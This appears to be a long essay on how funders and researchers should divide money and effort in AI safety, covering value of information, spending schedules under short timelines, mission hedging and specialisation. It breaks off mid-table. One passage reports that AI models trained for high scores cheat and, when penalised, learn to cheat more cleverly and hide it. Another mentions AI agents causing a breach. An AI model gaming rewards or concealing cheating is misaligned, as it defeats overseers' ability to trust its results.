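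A funder who can afford both bets should usually start them together. This yields 5.5 whatever the deadline, which is better than starting with B unless s is above about 97%. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to run several research programmes at once, even when only one has to succeed.

Research results can also be unreliable. Suppose the pilot study in the first example gives the right answer only 80% of the time. The value of information falls from 0.0175 to 0.0065 points per $10 million, so with $90 million left to spend, the pilot barely repays its cost. If the pilot is right less than about 68% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the funder would still prefer interpretability even after a good result.

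This problem is severe in alignment research. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that current training methods produce AI models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A fall in observed cheating could therefore mean either that a safety technique works or that it has taught the model to hide its cheating.

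In the search between A and B, suppose B fails but looks like a success 10% of the time. A funder who starts with B will then sometimes stop with nothing and never try A, which lowers the value of the search from 5.6 to 5.24. If evaluators would recognise a success in B less than about 45% of the time, and an unrecognised success is useless, B's reservation value drops below A's and it becomes better to start with A.

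Researchers also disagree about bets the field made years ago. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanks people who pursued ambitious safety research that has not worked out, or not yet, and complains that jobs and funding reward less ambitious work. A commenter, Buck, replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. This is one person's judgement, but it concerns one of the best-known agendas in AI safety. A funder who waits for a clear verdict on interpretability before deciding whether to fund more of it could wait a long time.

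### How much money should go to exploring

In one study, researchers ran more than 300 million simulations to find the best way to divide a charitable budget of $10 million to $1 billion between developing new interventions and paying for existing ones. Across the simulations, the average cost-effectiveness of a new intervention ranged from 10% to 110% of that of the best existing one, with a standard deviation of 1% to 100%. Some simulations drew cost-effectiveness from a normal distribution and others from a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme successes are more common.

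For each scenario, the researchers tried funding zero to 1,000 research projects and giving the remaining money to the best interventions available. With a budget of $100 million or more, the best plan initially put at least 52% of annual spending into research. At $1 billion, this share rose to 64% to 72%. This plan did 23% to 56% more good than spending everything on existing interventions. By the researchers' count, GiveWell had put only 1.6% of its grant money since 2014 into projects with a research component, and Open Philanthropy about 25%.

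Funding so many projects makes sense because only the best result counts, as in Weitzman's problem. It can be worthwhile even if most new interventions are worse than the current best, as long as a few are much better and funders switch to them. Spending more than half the budget on such projects still seemed right when new interventions were on average only half as cost-effective as the best existing one.

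One reader objected that even half may be too optimistic, because the best existing interventions are extreme outliers. The researchers gave all their scenarios equal weight instead of estimating which were realistic. They also assumed that once someone found a better intervention, money would move to it, which requires people to recognise that it is better. Research's long-run share is also unclear, because a footnote puts it at about 28.6% of all the money ever spent on a cause, while a reply to a reader describes an even split over time.

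How budget size affects the share to spend on research depends on how good a discovery can be. Suppose each research project costs $1 million and has a 1 in 20 chance of finding an intervention twice as good as the current best, and that nothing better exists. With $100 million, the best plan is to fund 19 projects, which take 19% of the money. With $1 billion, the best plan is to fund 62, which take only 6%, since at least one will almost certainly succeed. The share spent on research falls here, whereas it rose with the budget in the simulation, because there is nothing further to find.

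The 52% figure is also hard to apply to AI safety, where most technical spending already goes to research and no intervention is as well tested as malaria nets. The closest equivalent is the choice between starting new research agendas and expanding known ones. The case for trying many agendas still applies, provided funders can tell which have succeeded.

### Spending now or saving

A funder who waits earns a return on the money saved and, with more time to learn, may choose better grants. But spending now lets work start immediately, so a researcher trained this year can train others next year.

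Saving a dollar for a year does more good than spending it now if (1 + r) × (1 − h) × g is greater than 1. Here r is the return on savings, h is the probability that within the year it becomes too late for money to help, and g is the good a dollar does next year relative to this year. With r at 5%, h at 10% and g at 1, the product is 0.945, so the funder should spend now. If a year of learning would make grants 15% better, the product rises to 1.09 and the funder should wait. But if h is 20%, the product is 0.97 even with the better grants, so the funder should spend now.

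Other donors also affect g. If they fund the best opportunities first, a dollar spent next year will do less. The totals for known funders suggest that giving to AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, which lowers g unless the number of good projects has grown as fast.

When to make grants is a separate question from which future they should prepare for. People who favour work aimed at short timelines argue that nobody can make up for neglecting it now. If AI arrives in 2028, only the work done by then will count, whereas an arrival in 2045 would give later donors many years to fill the gaps, with much more knowledge of the systems involved.

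The counterargument is that work for long timelines has more room to grow. A new doctoral programme would contribute almost nothing by 2028, but by 2045 its graduates may have trained several more generations of researchers. This is why extra money did more for the late scenario in the second of Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models.

The table gives the break-even probability of early AI arrival, above which the next dollar should go to short-timeline work. It assumes that AI arrives either early or late, that success is equally valuable in both cases, and that total funding by the time it matters will be five times as large in the late scenario as in the early one.

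| Returns | Long-timeline work doesn't grow | A dollar of long-timeline work grows into three |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 17% | 38% |
| Square root | 31% | 57% |

A funder who thinks there is a 60% chance of early arrival should give the next dollar to short-timeline work in all four cases, while one who thinks the chance is 25% should do so only in the first case. These thresholds apply only to the next dollar. Because returns diminish, a large funder will usually fund both short- and long-timeline work.

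### A spending schedule from 2022

In 2022, researchers built a detailed model of when to spend money on AI safety. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research, meaning the knowledge and people that would make an advanced AI system safe. The funder also spends some on influencing how companies and governments develop AI, and keeps the rest invested.

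Each year's spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. Either stock can lose value over time, for example when old safety results no longer apply to new systems. Influence also becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. The two stocks determine how well prepared the world is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) appears.

The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The researchers weighted the probability of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives that year, and used numerical methods to find the spending schedule with the highest total. Users could enter their own assumptions about timelines, interest rates, returns and the difficulty of the problem, and could include a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that gives the funder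 time to spend its remaining money.

The researchers concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated the actual rate at no more than 3%. In the hardest version of the problem, the best average rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 35% a year if the median arrival date was 2030, and 6.5% if it was 2050. The best schedule generally did between 5% and 35% better than a projection of the existing spending rate. A gain of 35% would turn a 20% chance of success into 27%.

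The best schedule's advantage over spending a steady 2% of capital a year on research and 2% on influence varied a lot with the inputs. The best schedule did 39.3% better in a case of medium difficulty with a median date of 2030, but only 1.55% better in the hardest case with a median date of 2050.

One reviewer supported the general approach for a funder who controls the whole budget, but warned that the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For instance, entering the money in a different unit changed the relative value of spending before and after the fire alarm. The researchers replied that their main results assumed no spending after the alarm. The reviewer also pointed out that several funders who respond to one another are in a strategic game, which can lead to a different spending schedule.

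Another reader thought such a rapid increase in spending would have been harmful. The model assumed an endless supply of worthwhile projects, each a little less useful than the last, but funders might already have paid for all the good ones. It also assumed that money would grow along a path fixed in advance, but FTX, whose foundation the researchers had named as one of the leading funders, went bankrupt that November.

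### What shorter timelines change

Expectations have changed a lot since then. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #194* said that many people had brought their timelines forward after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on how fast AI research was accelerating. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now puts an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, in 2027. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin).

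The shortest timelines in the 2022 model had a median eight years away, so the model doesn't give a spending rate for a median of one or two years. A simpler calculation shows that shorter timelines call for faster spending. It assumes that the good done by each year's spending is proportional to the logarithm of the amount, that spending does good only before AI arrives, and that the chance of AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, stays constant. If the median arrival date is T years away, the best plan is to spend the remaining money at an annual rate of ln(2)/T, whatever the interest rate. Without interest, the funder will have spent half its money by the median date.

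Under this rule, a funder whose median AI timeline is 28 years (2050, as seen from 2022) spends about 2% of its money in the first year. The share rises to 8% with a median of eight years, 29% with two years and 50% with one year. The 2022 model gave much higher rates at the same timelines, so the rule is more reliable for the direction of change in spending than for the exact amount.

Funders may have too few staff to spend that fast. To give away $1 billion a year, Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers would each have to direct between $17 million and $33 million, and Hazell thought the total might eventually reach several billion. 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy because there are few grantmakers. Leicht thinks new donors who find too few options in Washington may hold off altogether. Hiring grantmakers and founding organisations are therefore among the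 most urgent things to fund if timelines are short.

Spending everything by 2028 would be a mistake if AI took longer. thezvi thinks a point of no return in 2027 is a real possibility but that people have revised their timelines too far. He advises readers to prepare also for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. A funder following the rule with a two-year median would still have about half its money at the end of 2028, and could then update its timelines and spend more slowly.

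### When the money depends on AI companies

A funder also has to decide how to hold the money it hasn't spent. Much of the wealth that may go to AI safety is in shares of AI companies, so future budgets depend on what those shares are worth.

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that new AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. He was drawing on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion. Fortune (2026) puts total American giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion, and cites a lower Forbes estimate of about $300 billion in new charitable wealth.

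The projection covers all causes, including children's savings and animal welfare, and nobody knows what share AI safety will receive. Even 5% of the projected $40 billion a year would be $2 billion, slightly more than the field's known funders expected to give in 2026.

Berger's figure depends on both companies going public, on their share prices holding up and on unusually fast giving. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that payout rates will end up "closer to the floor than the ceiling". At a payout rate of 5% a year instead of 10%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would provide $18.5 billion a year.

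Only one of the two listings has happened so far. Anthropic sold shares at $83 on 19 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

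Anthropic's valuation has already moved a lot. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after a market fall in November. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, reports that the shares had dropped below $83 within a week of the listing.

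WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion at the listing price. The pledged shares were worth about $131 billion at the first day's close, and would be worth $22 billion if they fell 80% from the listing price. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest listings ever by the financial firm Truist, which found that more than half of the stocks lost at least 50% at some point in their first year.

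A crash would also affect the field's established donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of Coefficient's money, invested early in Anthropic, and the New York Times expected his stake to be worth billions, according to Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate a breach by its own AI agents, and which is partly funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

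In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low" and passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI. He collected comments from only about five people, and neither he nor they measured the exposure.

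Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth far less in a world where AI had stalled. That is a strong claim, since each additional dollar does more when the field has less funding. If total funding fell by 80% and the problem stayed equally urgent, the next dollar would be five times as valuable under logarithmic returns. Money would be worth less than before the crash only if the crash also made safety work more than 80% less useful, or more than 55% less useful under square-root returns.

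A stall in AI progress might do that, but AI shares can fall for other reasons. Chen mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, which could make its shares worthless while AI development carried on. Investors have also worried about the debt behind new data centres. A crash could damage policy work even if the technology kept improving, because the people who had warned about AI might look like alarmists for a few years.

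Some donors keep AI shares because the shares should do well if AI advances quickly, which is when they expect to need the money most. This strategy is called mission hedging. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a donated dollar is three times as useful if progress is fast. Shares worth $100 million rise to $150 million under fast progress and fall to $50 million under slow progress. If each fast-progress dollar counts three times, the shares are worth 0.5 × 150 × 3 + 0.5 × 50 = 250 on average, while $100 million in cash is worth 200.

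But this assumes that other donors' wealth stays the same. If they all hold AI shares too, they have more to give if progress is fast and less if it is slow. With logarithmic returns, a dollar's usefulness becomes 3/1.5 = 2 under fast progress and 1/0.5 = 2 under slow progress. Shares and cash are then both worth 200, and the small donor gains nothing from the hedge. If fast progress made money only twice as useful, rather than three times, the donor would do better to sell the shares.

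A donor with long timelines can sell shares to reduce their exposure and save the proceeds for later. In August, wealth advisers said that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were already diversifying because they feared a bubble (The News International, *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees*, 2026). But WFTV reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, after Kokotajlo's baseline year has begun.

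## What one person should work on

A funder with $100 million usually does best to spread it over several strategies, but someone with one career and a few thousand dollars to give usually does best to pick one, even if they agree with the funder about the ideal portfolio for the field. If half of all effort should go to alignment theory, half of the researchers can work on it full-time instead of every researcher spending half of each week on it.

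This advice assumes that people get more done per hour in a subject they know well, that one person contributes too little to change what the next hour or dollar achieves, and that people differ in what they are good at.

### Increasing returns to expertise

Suppose a researcher's output on an agenda is proportional to the hours spent on it raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the hours multiplies the output by 2.8. If a full year on one agenda produces 1 unit of work, half a year produces 0.5^1.5 = 0.354 units. A researcher who splits the year equally between theory and interpretability therefore produces 0.707 units, 29% less than a full year on one of them would produce. Splitting the year 80/20 loses about 20%, and dividing it equally among three agendas loses 42%.

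The exponent is invented, but anyone who has changed fields will recognize part of the effect. In *Specialists and Generalists*, Anderson (2011) lists some of the work involved in entering a new field, such as learning its jargon, getting to know its people and reading its literature. Anderson cites a 2010 study by Adamic and colleagues, who found that more focused contributors to academic research, patents and Wikipedia tended to have more impact. This is only a correlation, and it may arise partly because people stay with subjects they are already good at.

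Each person's work can have increasing returns even when the agenda as a whole has diminishing returns. A theorist gets better with practice, but the hundredth theorist on an agenda finds that others have already taken the easiest problems. Suppose a field of 100 researchers wants to divide its effort equally between two agendas. If 50 people work full time on each, each agenda gets 50 units of work a year. If all 100 split their weeks between the two, each agenda gets about 35. The effort is still divided equally, but the field loses as much work as if 29 full-time researchers had quit.

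Organisations face a similar choice. 80,000 Hours used to cover many causes but decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI. It said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and that people might disagree if they had other views about AI timelines or more faith in its older strategy.

### The small donor

Splitting a gift doesn't waste expertise in this way, but a small donor still has a reason to give to only one strategy. In the earlier example, donors had spent $70 million on theory, $20 million on interpretability and $10 million on policy. Assuming logarithmic returns, policy was the best use of about the next $3.3 million, so a donor with less than that should give it all to policy.

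If a donor with $100,000 instead divides it 50/30/20 because those are the right shares for the whole field, the parts earn different marginal returns and together achieve about 40% less than the full amount would in policy. A donor with $5 million has just enough to make splitting it worthwhile, and should give $4 million to policy and $1 million to interpretability.

These figures don't account for differences between grants within a bet, and a donor may know of one that is much better than the others. Suppose a donor knows an interpretability researcher who would achieve twice as much per dollar as the typical next grant in that field. Funding this researcher would return 0.03 units per million dollars, more than policy's 0.02.

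thezvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, argues that the best places to give are those where the donor has such local knowledge. He has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. Large funders have probably paid for the obvious good projects already, so a stranger who picks from what remains may be choosing among projects that others had good reason to turn down. A donor who knows that the others simply never heard of the project can be more confident.

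Looking for a better grant also takes time, and thezvi advises small donors to check only as much as is worth that time. If someone giving $5,000 hopes to find a charity that does 20% more good, the potential gain is equivalent to giving another $1,000. If they value their time at $50 an hour, that gain justifies at most 20 hours of searching.

### Comparative advantage and personal fit

Researchers can't switch strategies as easily as funders can move money, so they also have to consider what they and their colleagues are good at. Suppose Ana is now a researcher instead of an adviser, and she and her colleague Ben can each work on theory or experiments. The table shows how much useful work each would produce in a year.

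| | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Suppose theory and experiments each need one person, and a unit of work counts equally in either. Ana would produce 10 units in theory or 8 in experiments, while Ben would produce 6 in theory or 2 in experiments. If Ana does theory and Ben does experiments, the total is 10 + 2 = 12. If they swap, it is 8 + 6 = 14. So Ana should do experiments, even though theory is her stronger subject and she is better at it than Ben. Moving from theory to experiments lowers her output by 2 units and would lower his by 4, so she has the comparative advantage in experiments.

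If the field doesn't need experiments, Ana and Ben should both work on theory, for a total of 16. If it needs someone doing each but a unit of experimental work is worth less than two thirds of a unit of theory, Ana should return to theory and Ben should do the experiments.

Textbook examples of comparative advantage usually compare ratios, because countries or workers can divide their time and trade the results. Ratios can mislead when each person has to take a whole job. Suppose Ben produced 3 in theory and 1.5 in experiments. The total would be 11.5 with Ben in experiments (10 + 1.5) and 11 with Ana there (8 + 3), because the move would reduce his output by 1.5 units and hers by 2. The ratios favour sending Ana, who would give up only 1.25 units of theory for each unit of experimental work, while Ben would give up 2.

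Ana can't work any of this out from her own row of the table, because she also needs Ben's numbers. In practice, neither of them knows even their own numbers very well.

How useful someone would be on a topic can matter more than how valuable that kind of work is in general. A comment on *Which questions can't we punt* considers strategy work that AI systems might later do themselves. If there is a 50% chance that they will do so much of it that today's work adds almost nothing, the value of doing it now falls by about half. But the commenter thinks one person's usefulness varies so much between topics that a twofold difference between categories often shouldn't decide what they work on.

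A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a person's productivity across topics follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that their productivity on about two thirds of topics is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If they compare a random topic from one category with a random topic from a category half as valuable, they would do more good on the second topic 31% of the time.

Finding out where one fits is worthwhile. *How to make career decisions and have impact* recommends tests aimed at the biggest uncertainty. For example, people can spend hours comparing two jobs when they most need to know whether either employer would hire them. They should apply to both to find out.

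### When similar people make the same choice

The analysis so far has followed the usual advice, as in *Thinking at the margin*, to judge a decision by what one more unit of resources would add. This works for one person while everyone else's choices stay fixed, but it can go wrong when many similar people do it at once.

Suppose 100 equally skilled researchers agree that 80 of them should work on a larger agenda and 20 on a smaller one, but they have to choose simultaneously and can't communicate. If they all reason in the same way from the same facts, all 100 will choose the same agenda.

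Each researcher can avoid this by choosing a policy that would work if everyone adopted it, such as picking the smaller agenda with probability 0.2. A researcher could do this by rolling a ten-sided die and joining the smaller agenda on a 1 or a 2. Of 100 researchers, 80 on average then choose the larger agenda, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. If returns follow the square root and 80/20 is the best split, this randomness reduces the field's results by only about 0.1%, compared with 11% if everyone joined the larger agenda and 55% if everyone joined the smaller one.

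When the other researchers choose between the two agendas at random, the agendas have roughly equal marginal returns, so a researcher gains almost nothing by picking one deliberately.

Randomising works less well in a small group, so the members should talk to each other and decide together who works on what. If five people want a split of four to one and each picks the smaller agenda with probability 0.2, there is a 33% chance that nobody picks it.

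The problem also disappears when people choose one after another and can see the current headcount. Each newcomer can then join whichever agenda has the higher marginal return, and the field approaches 80/20 by itself. But the problem returns if the headcount is out of date. For example, if 30 graduates read in last year's survey that an agenda needs ten more people, all 30 may decide to join it. If they can't find out what the others are doing, each should join with a probability of about one third.

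Small donors can make the same mistake. Suppose a thousand people with $10,000 each look at the 70/20/10 totals and all give to policy. Policy's total rises from $10 million to $20 million, and its marginal return falls to 0.01, below interpretability's 0.015. The best split of their combined $10 million is $6 million for policy and $4 million for interpretability. Money can be split without loss, so each donor can give $6,000 to policy and $4,000 to interpretability instead of choosing one at random. This is an exception to the rule that a small donor should pick one bet, and it applies only if the donors give at the same time and for the same reasons.

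### Dice or one's own judgement

Researchers who choose an agenda at random ignore what they know about themselves. Suppose 20 of the 100 researchers would each produce 2 units in the smaller agenda, the other 80 would each produce 1, and all 100 are equally good in the larger agenda. If everyone randomises, about 4 of the talented 20 join the smaller agenda along with about 16 others, and together they produce about 24 units. If all 20 join and nobody else does, they produce 40, and the larger agenda's output stays the same.

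A better policy than rolling the die would therefore be for people to join the smaller agenda if their relative fit for it is in the top fifth. Each agenda would then get the right number of people, and those with the best relative fit. This requires people to know roughly how they compare with the rest, and some will overestimate themselves.

Disagreement about the evidence can also spread people out. If about a fifth of researchers favour the smaller agenda, everyone can follow their own judgement and the split will still be near 80/20. But the share could just as well be 3%, leaving the agenda with far fewer people. Randomising is most useful when people have the same evidence and similar skills, must choose before they can see what others do, and would find it hard to switch later. Few career decisions meet all these conditions, because people can usually ask what others are working on.

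### How marginal thinking changes the people it judges

thezvi has a different complaint about thinking only at the margin, which applies even to a single funder. He argues that it rewards organisations for putting their most important work in danger.

Suppose a charity has $1 million and two projects that cost $1 million each. Its core project would do 10 units of good and its side project would do 2. A donor with another $1 million can support the charity or spend the money elsewhere, where it would do 5 units. If the charity pays for the core project, the donor could add only 2 units by funding the side project, so the donor spends the money elsewhere and the total is 10 + 5 = 15. If the charity pays for the side project first and then announces that its core project is about to collapse, the donor's money appears to be worth 10 units there. The donor rescues the core project, and the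 total is 2 + 10 = 12.

It is a mistake for a donor to become known for always paying to rescue charities, because this gives charities a reason to create emergencies, even if each rescue is the best use of the money at the time. thezvi says that donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" are defecting, meaning that they leave others to carry costs they should share. He also favours rewarding people for what they have already achieved. Such a reward can't change the finished work, but people who expect to be rewarded this way have more reason to do good work.

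The argument is stronger for a large, predictable funder than for someone who gives once and anonymously, because no charity will plan around that person's habits.

### Trying several things early in a career

People at the start of a career don't yet know what their own row in Ana and Ben's table would contain, so they have good reason to try more than one agenda. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Alex Lawsen said that learning and prestigious internships are often useful later, but often mean not doing the most good right away. The programme's list of common career mistakes includes feeling that one has to work directly on AI immediately.

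Suppose a graduate has ten years to work and two agendas to choose from. In each, they are equally likely to be an ordinary researcher or one who produces twice as much. Output again grows with time to the power 1.5, and an ordinary researcher's first year counts as 1 unit. A graduate who picks an agenda and stays regardless of fit produces about 47 units on average. One who takes six months to find out how well they fit, and moves to the other agenda if they are ordinary, produces about 54 units, or 13% more, even if those who move gain nothing from the six months.

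The advantage depends on having enough time. A graduate who is an ordinary researcher should stay put if they have less than about 2.1 years in total, including the six months. If one month is enough to learn the same thing, moving is worthwhile with as little as four or five months in total. Short timelines therefore favour tests that take weeks over ones that take years, but they aren't a reason to skip testing.

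The right balance also depends on what someone can already do. 80,000 Hours (2026) advises people to weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. It notes that a recent graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage. The official would give up far more by spending a year in training.

The graduate can explore this way and still concentrate, by working on one agenda at a time and switching after learning something. Someone who splits every week evenly between two agendas for ten years finds out in the first year which one suits them, but loses the benefits of concentration for the other nine.

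### Very productive researchers

Counting researchers assumes that they contribute roughly equal amounts, and they may not. A person's output could depend on the product of many factors, such as time, drive, judgement about which problems to attack, good collaborators and access to computing power. Compared with someone average on all of eight such factors, a person 20% better on each would then produce 4.3 times as much, and a person 20% worse on each about a sixth as much.

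When a few researchers produce much of a field's useful work, an 80/20 split of people might be a 50/50 split of useful work, depending on which agenda the best researchers work on. Randomising also becomes less reliable. If ten of the 100 researchers produce half of the output, the larger agenda still gets 80% of the work on average, but the standard deviation rises from 4 percentage points to 6.7.

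Large differences in how much a researcher would get done in each area usually strengthen the case for choosing work by personal fit instead of by which area is short of resources. With the 70/20/10 totals, the next unit of resources does 2.8 times as much good in policy as in theory (0.02 against 0.007), so a researcher who is equally good at both should work on policy. A mathematician who would get five times as much done in theory should stay there, and can give spare money to policy.

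Few people can tell in advance whether they are exceptional, or at what. A brilliant record in mathematics is better evidence of how well someone would do at theory than at persuading legislators.

### The undersupply of generalists

If everybody specialises, there may be nobody who can connect the fields or work in the gaps between them. Anderson built a model to find out when people choose to be generalists and whether enough of them do.

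The model has two disciplines, each with its own set of skills. Suppose each set has three skills, and everyone has four units of effort. Entering a discipline takes one unit, and so does learning a skill. A specialist can learn all three skills in one discipline, while a generalist uses two units to enter both and can learn only one skill in each.

Now suppose that problems are hard, and each skill has only a 10% chance of solving a given problem. A specialist succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, and a generalist with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If people can work on problems in either discipline, nobody has a reason to be a generalist.

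Anderson then adds barriers between the disciplines. People may not understand the other discipline's jargon, get funding for work in it or even know what its open problems are. A specialist can therefore work only on problems in their own discipline. If 80% of problems arise in discipline A, a specialist there has a 0.8 × 27% = 22% chance of solving the next problem, which is still better than the generalist's 19%. So everybody specialises in A, and nobody can solve the 20% of problems that arise in B.

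| Ten people who are | Chance that at least one solves the next problem, % |
|---|---|
| All specialists in A | 77 |
| Seven specialists in A, three in B | 83 |
| All generalists | 88 |

A team of eight generalists and two specialists in A does slightly better still. But individuals comparing their own chances of success have no reason to become generalists, because they have a 22% chance as specialists and a 19% chance as generalists. A tenth specialist in A mostly duplicates the work of the other nine, but that doesn't affect the tenth specialist's own chance of success.

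This conflict grows as problems get harder. If each skill solved the next problem half the time, a generalist would have a 75% chance of success and a specialist in A 70%, so people would become generalists without encouragement. Anderson concludes that subsidising broad training would help society where generalists are scarce. In an extension of the model, problems have several parts that call for different disciplines. Being a generalist can then be an individual's best choice even without barriers, if using the right tool for each part matters enough.

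Some problems in AI policy require knowledge of more than one field. Somebody who drafts a rule on testing AI models needs to know what the tests can detect, but few lawyers or interpretability researchers know both subjects. Making new fields easier to learn would also help, because people would then choose to become generalists more often.

The model leaves out much of what makes expertise valuable, though. Its skills never build on one another, so having two skills doesn't make a third more useful. It also treats ten people's attempts as independent even when they all use the same skills. In the outside evidence Anderson cites, whether generalists or specialists do better depends on the job. Philip Tetlock found that generalists tend to be better forecasters, while several medical studies found that patients tend to do better with specialists than with general practitioners.

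One person should ask what their field is missing. A generalist, for example, is more valuable in a field full of specialists who can't follow each other's work than in one where everyone already knows a little about everything.

### Specialities that go out of date

A long specialisation is worthwhile only if the subject still matters at the end. Suppose six years of training triple what a person produces each year afterwards. If the subject is certain to stay useful, someone who trains first needs nine years, including the training, to match the total output of someone who starts work immediately. Now suppose there is a fixed chance each year that AI progress makes the whole subject useless. Over a long career, training has the higher expected output only if that chance is below about 17% a year. At 17%, the subject has about a one-in-three chance of still being useful after six years,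 (1 − 0.17)⁶, which cancels out the tripled output.

Many people in AI safety would put the risk higher than that. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly below 50%. He wants plans that work both in that case and if progress is slower. A plan to train for six years before doing useful work doesn't meet that standard. A doctorate on a safety problem that matters today might, because a good student can contribute in the first year and still have a career if progress is slow.

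Learning two specialities in case one becomes useless gives a person a better chance of having something to offer, but it doesn't raise their expected output. If each speciality has the same chance of surviving, a person who splits their time still produces 29% less on average than someone who learns only one.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the only lasting strategy is to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear, according to SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). But each move gives up some expertise, so the decision to move has to account for that loss.

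### When to switch projects

In October 2026, Rob Wiblin advised staff at AI companies whose projects might have been "overtaken by events" (80,000 Hours, 2026). He asked them to reconsider whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, or to stop it from going badly wrong. If it wasn't, he said, they should move immediately.

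Suppose a researcher has spent three years on a project and expects two more before the crucial events. If total output grows with time to the power 1.5, staying adds 5^1.5 − 3^1.5 = 6.0 units of work, while starting elsewhere adds only 2^1.5 = 2.8. Moving is therefore justified only if each unit of work on the new project is worth at least 2.1 times as much as a unit on the old one. If half of the researcher's experience carries over, the required ratio falls to 1.3.

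That is a high bar for someone who has to start from nothing, and short timelines raise it. With ten years left instead of two, the new project would need to be only about 1.3 times as valuable as the old one, even if no experience carried over. Events can also lower the bar by sharply reducing the old project's value. If a new kind of AI model makes its remaining work half as useful, the researcher with two years left should switch to any project even slightly more valuable than the old one used to be.

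The arithmetic also supports Wiblin's advice to move at once. Suppose the new project is three times as valuable as the old one. Measured in the old project's terms, moving now achieves 8.5 units and staying for both years achieves 6.0. Spending one more year on the old project and then moving achieves 5.8, less than never moving. A researcher who has decided to leave shouldn't stay another year to finish something, unless the finished result is worth much more than the work so far.

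Public advice like this reaches many similar people at once. If 200 employees read it and all notice the same gap, which has room for 20 people, they would do better to ask the team they want to join how many more people it needs than to each decide at random, with a 10% chance of moving.

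## Whether individual choices add up to a good division of labour

The researchers in the last few examples wanted whatever was best for their field, and only had to work out who should do what. Real researchers also want jobs, prizes and credit for their discoveries. The philosopher Philip Kitcher found that such motives can improve the division of cognitive labour, meaning how members of a research community spread themselves over rival approaches.

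### Kitcher's problem

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) starts with a fable about 18th-century chemistry. Until noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence gives a probability of 0.51 to the phlogiston theory, in which burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and 0.49 to Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. An experiment at noon reverses these probabilities. If all chemists work on the better-supported theory, nobody develops Lavoisier's before noon, and nobody defends the old one once the news has spread. Each chemist has responded correctly to the evidence, but anyone in charge of the whole profession would have wanted some people working on each theory throughout.

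One reply is that chemists can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher agrees that the community cares about who works on what, but he doesn't think this removes the problem. People who only want to hold true beliefs themselves should work on the theory they think is true. They have a reason to work on the other only once they consider what their colleagues are doing. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if it was unreasonable at the time.

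In a small example of his model, twenty researchers choose between two approaches to a problem, at most one of which can work. With n people, the first succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.2n)) and the second with probability 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.2n)). The 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances of success with unlimited staff. The part in brackets rises from 0 towards 1 as people join, and each newcomer closes about 18% of the remaining gap.

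| Researchers on first / second approach | First succeeds, % | Second succeeds, % | Either succeeds, % |
|---|---|---|---|
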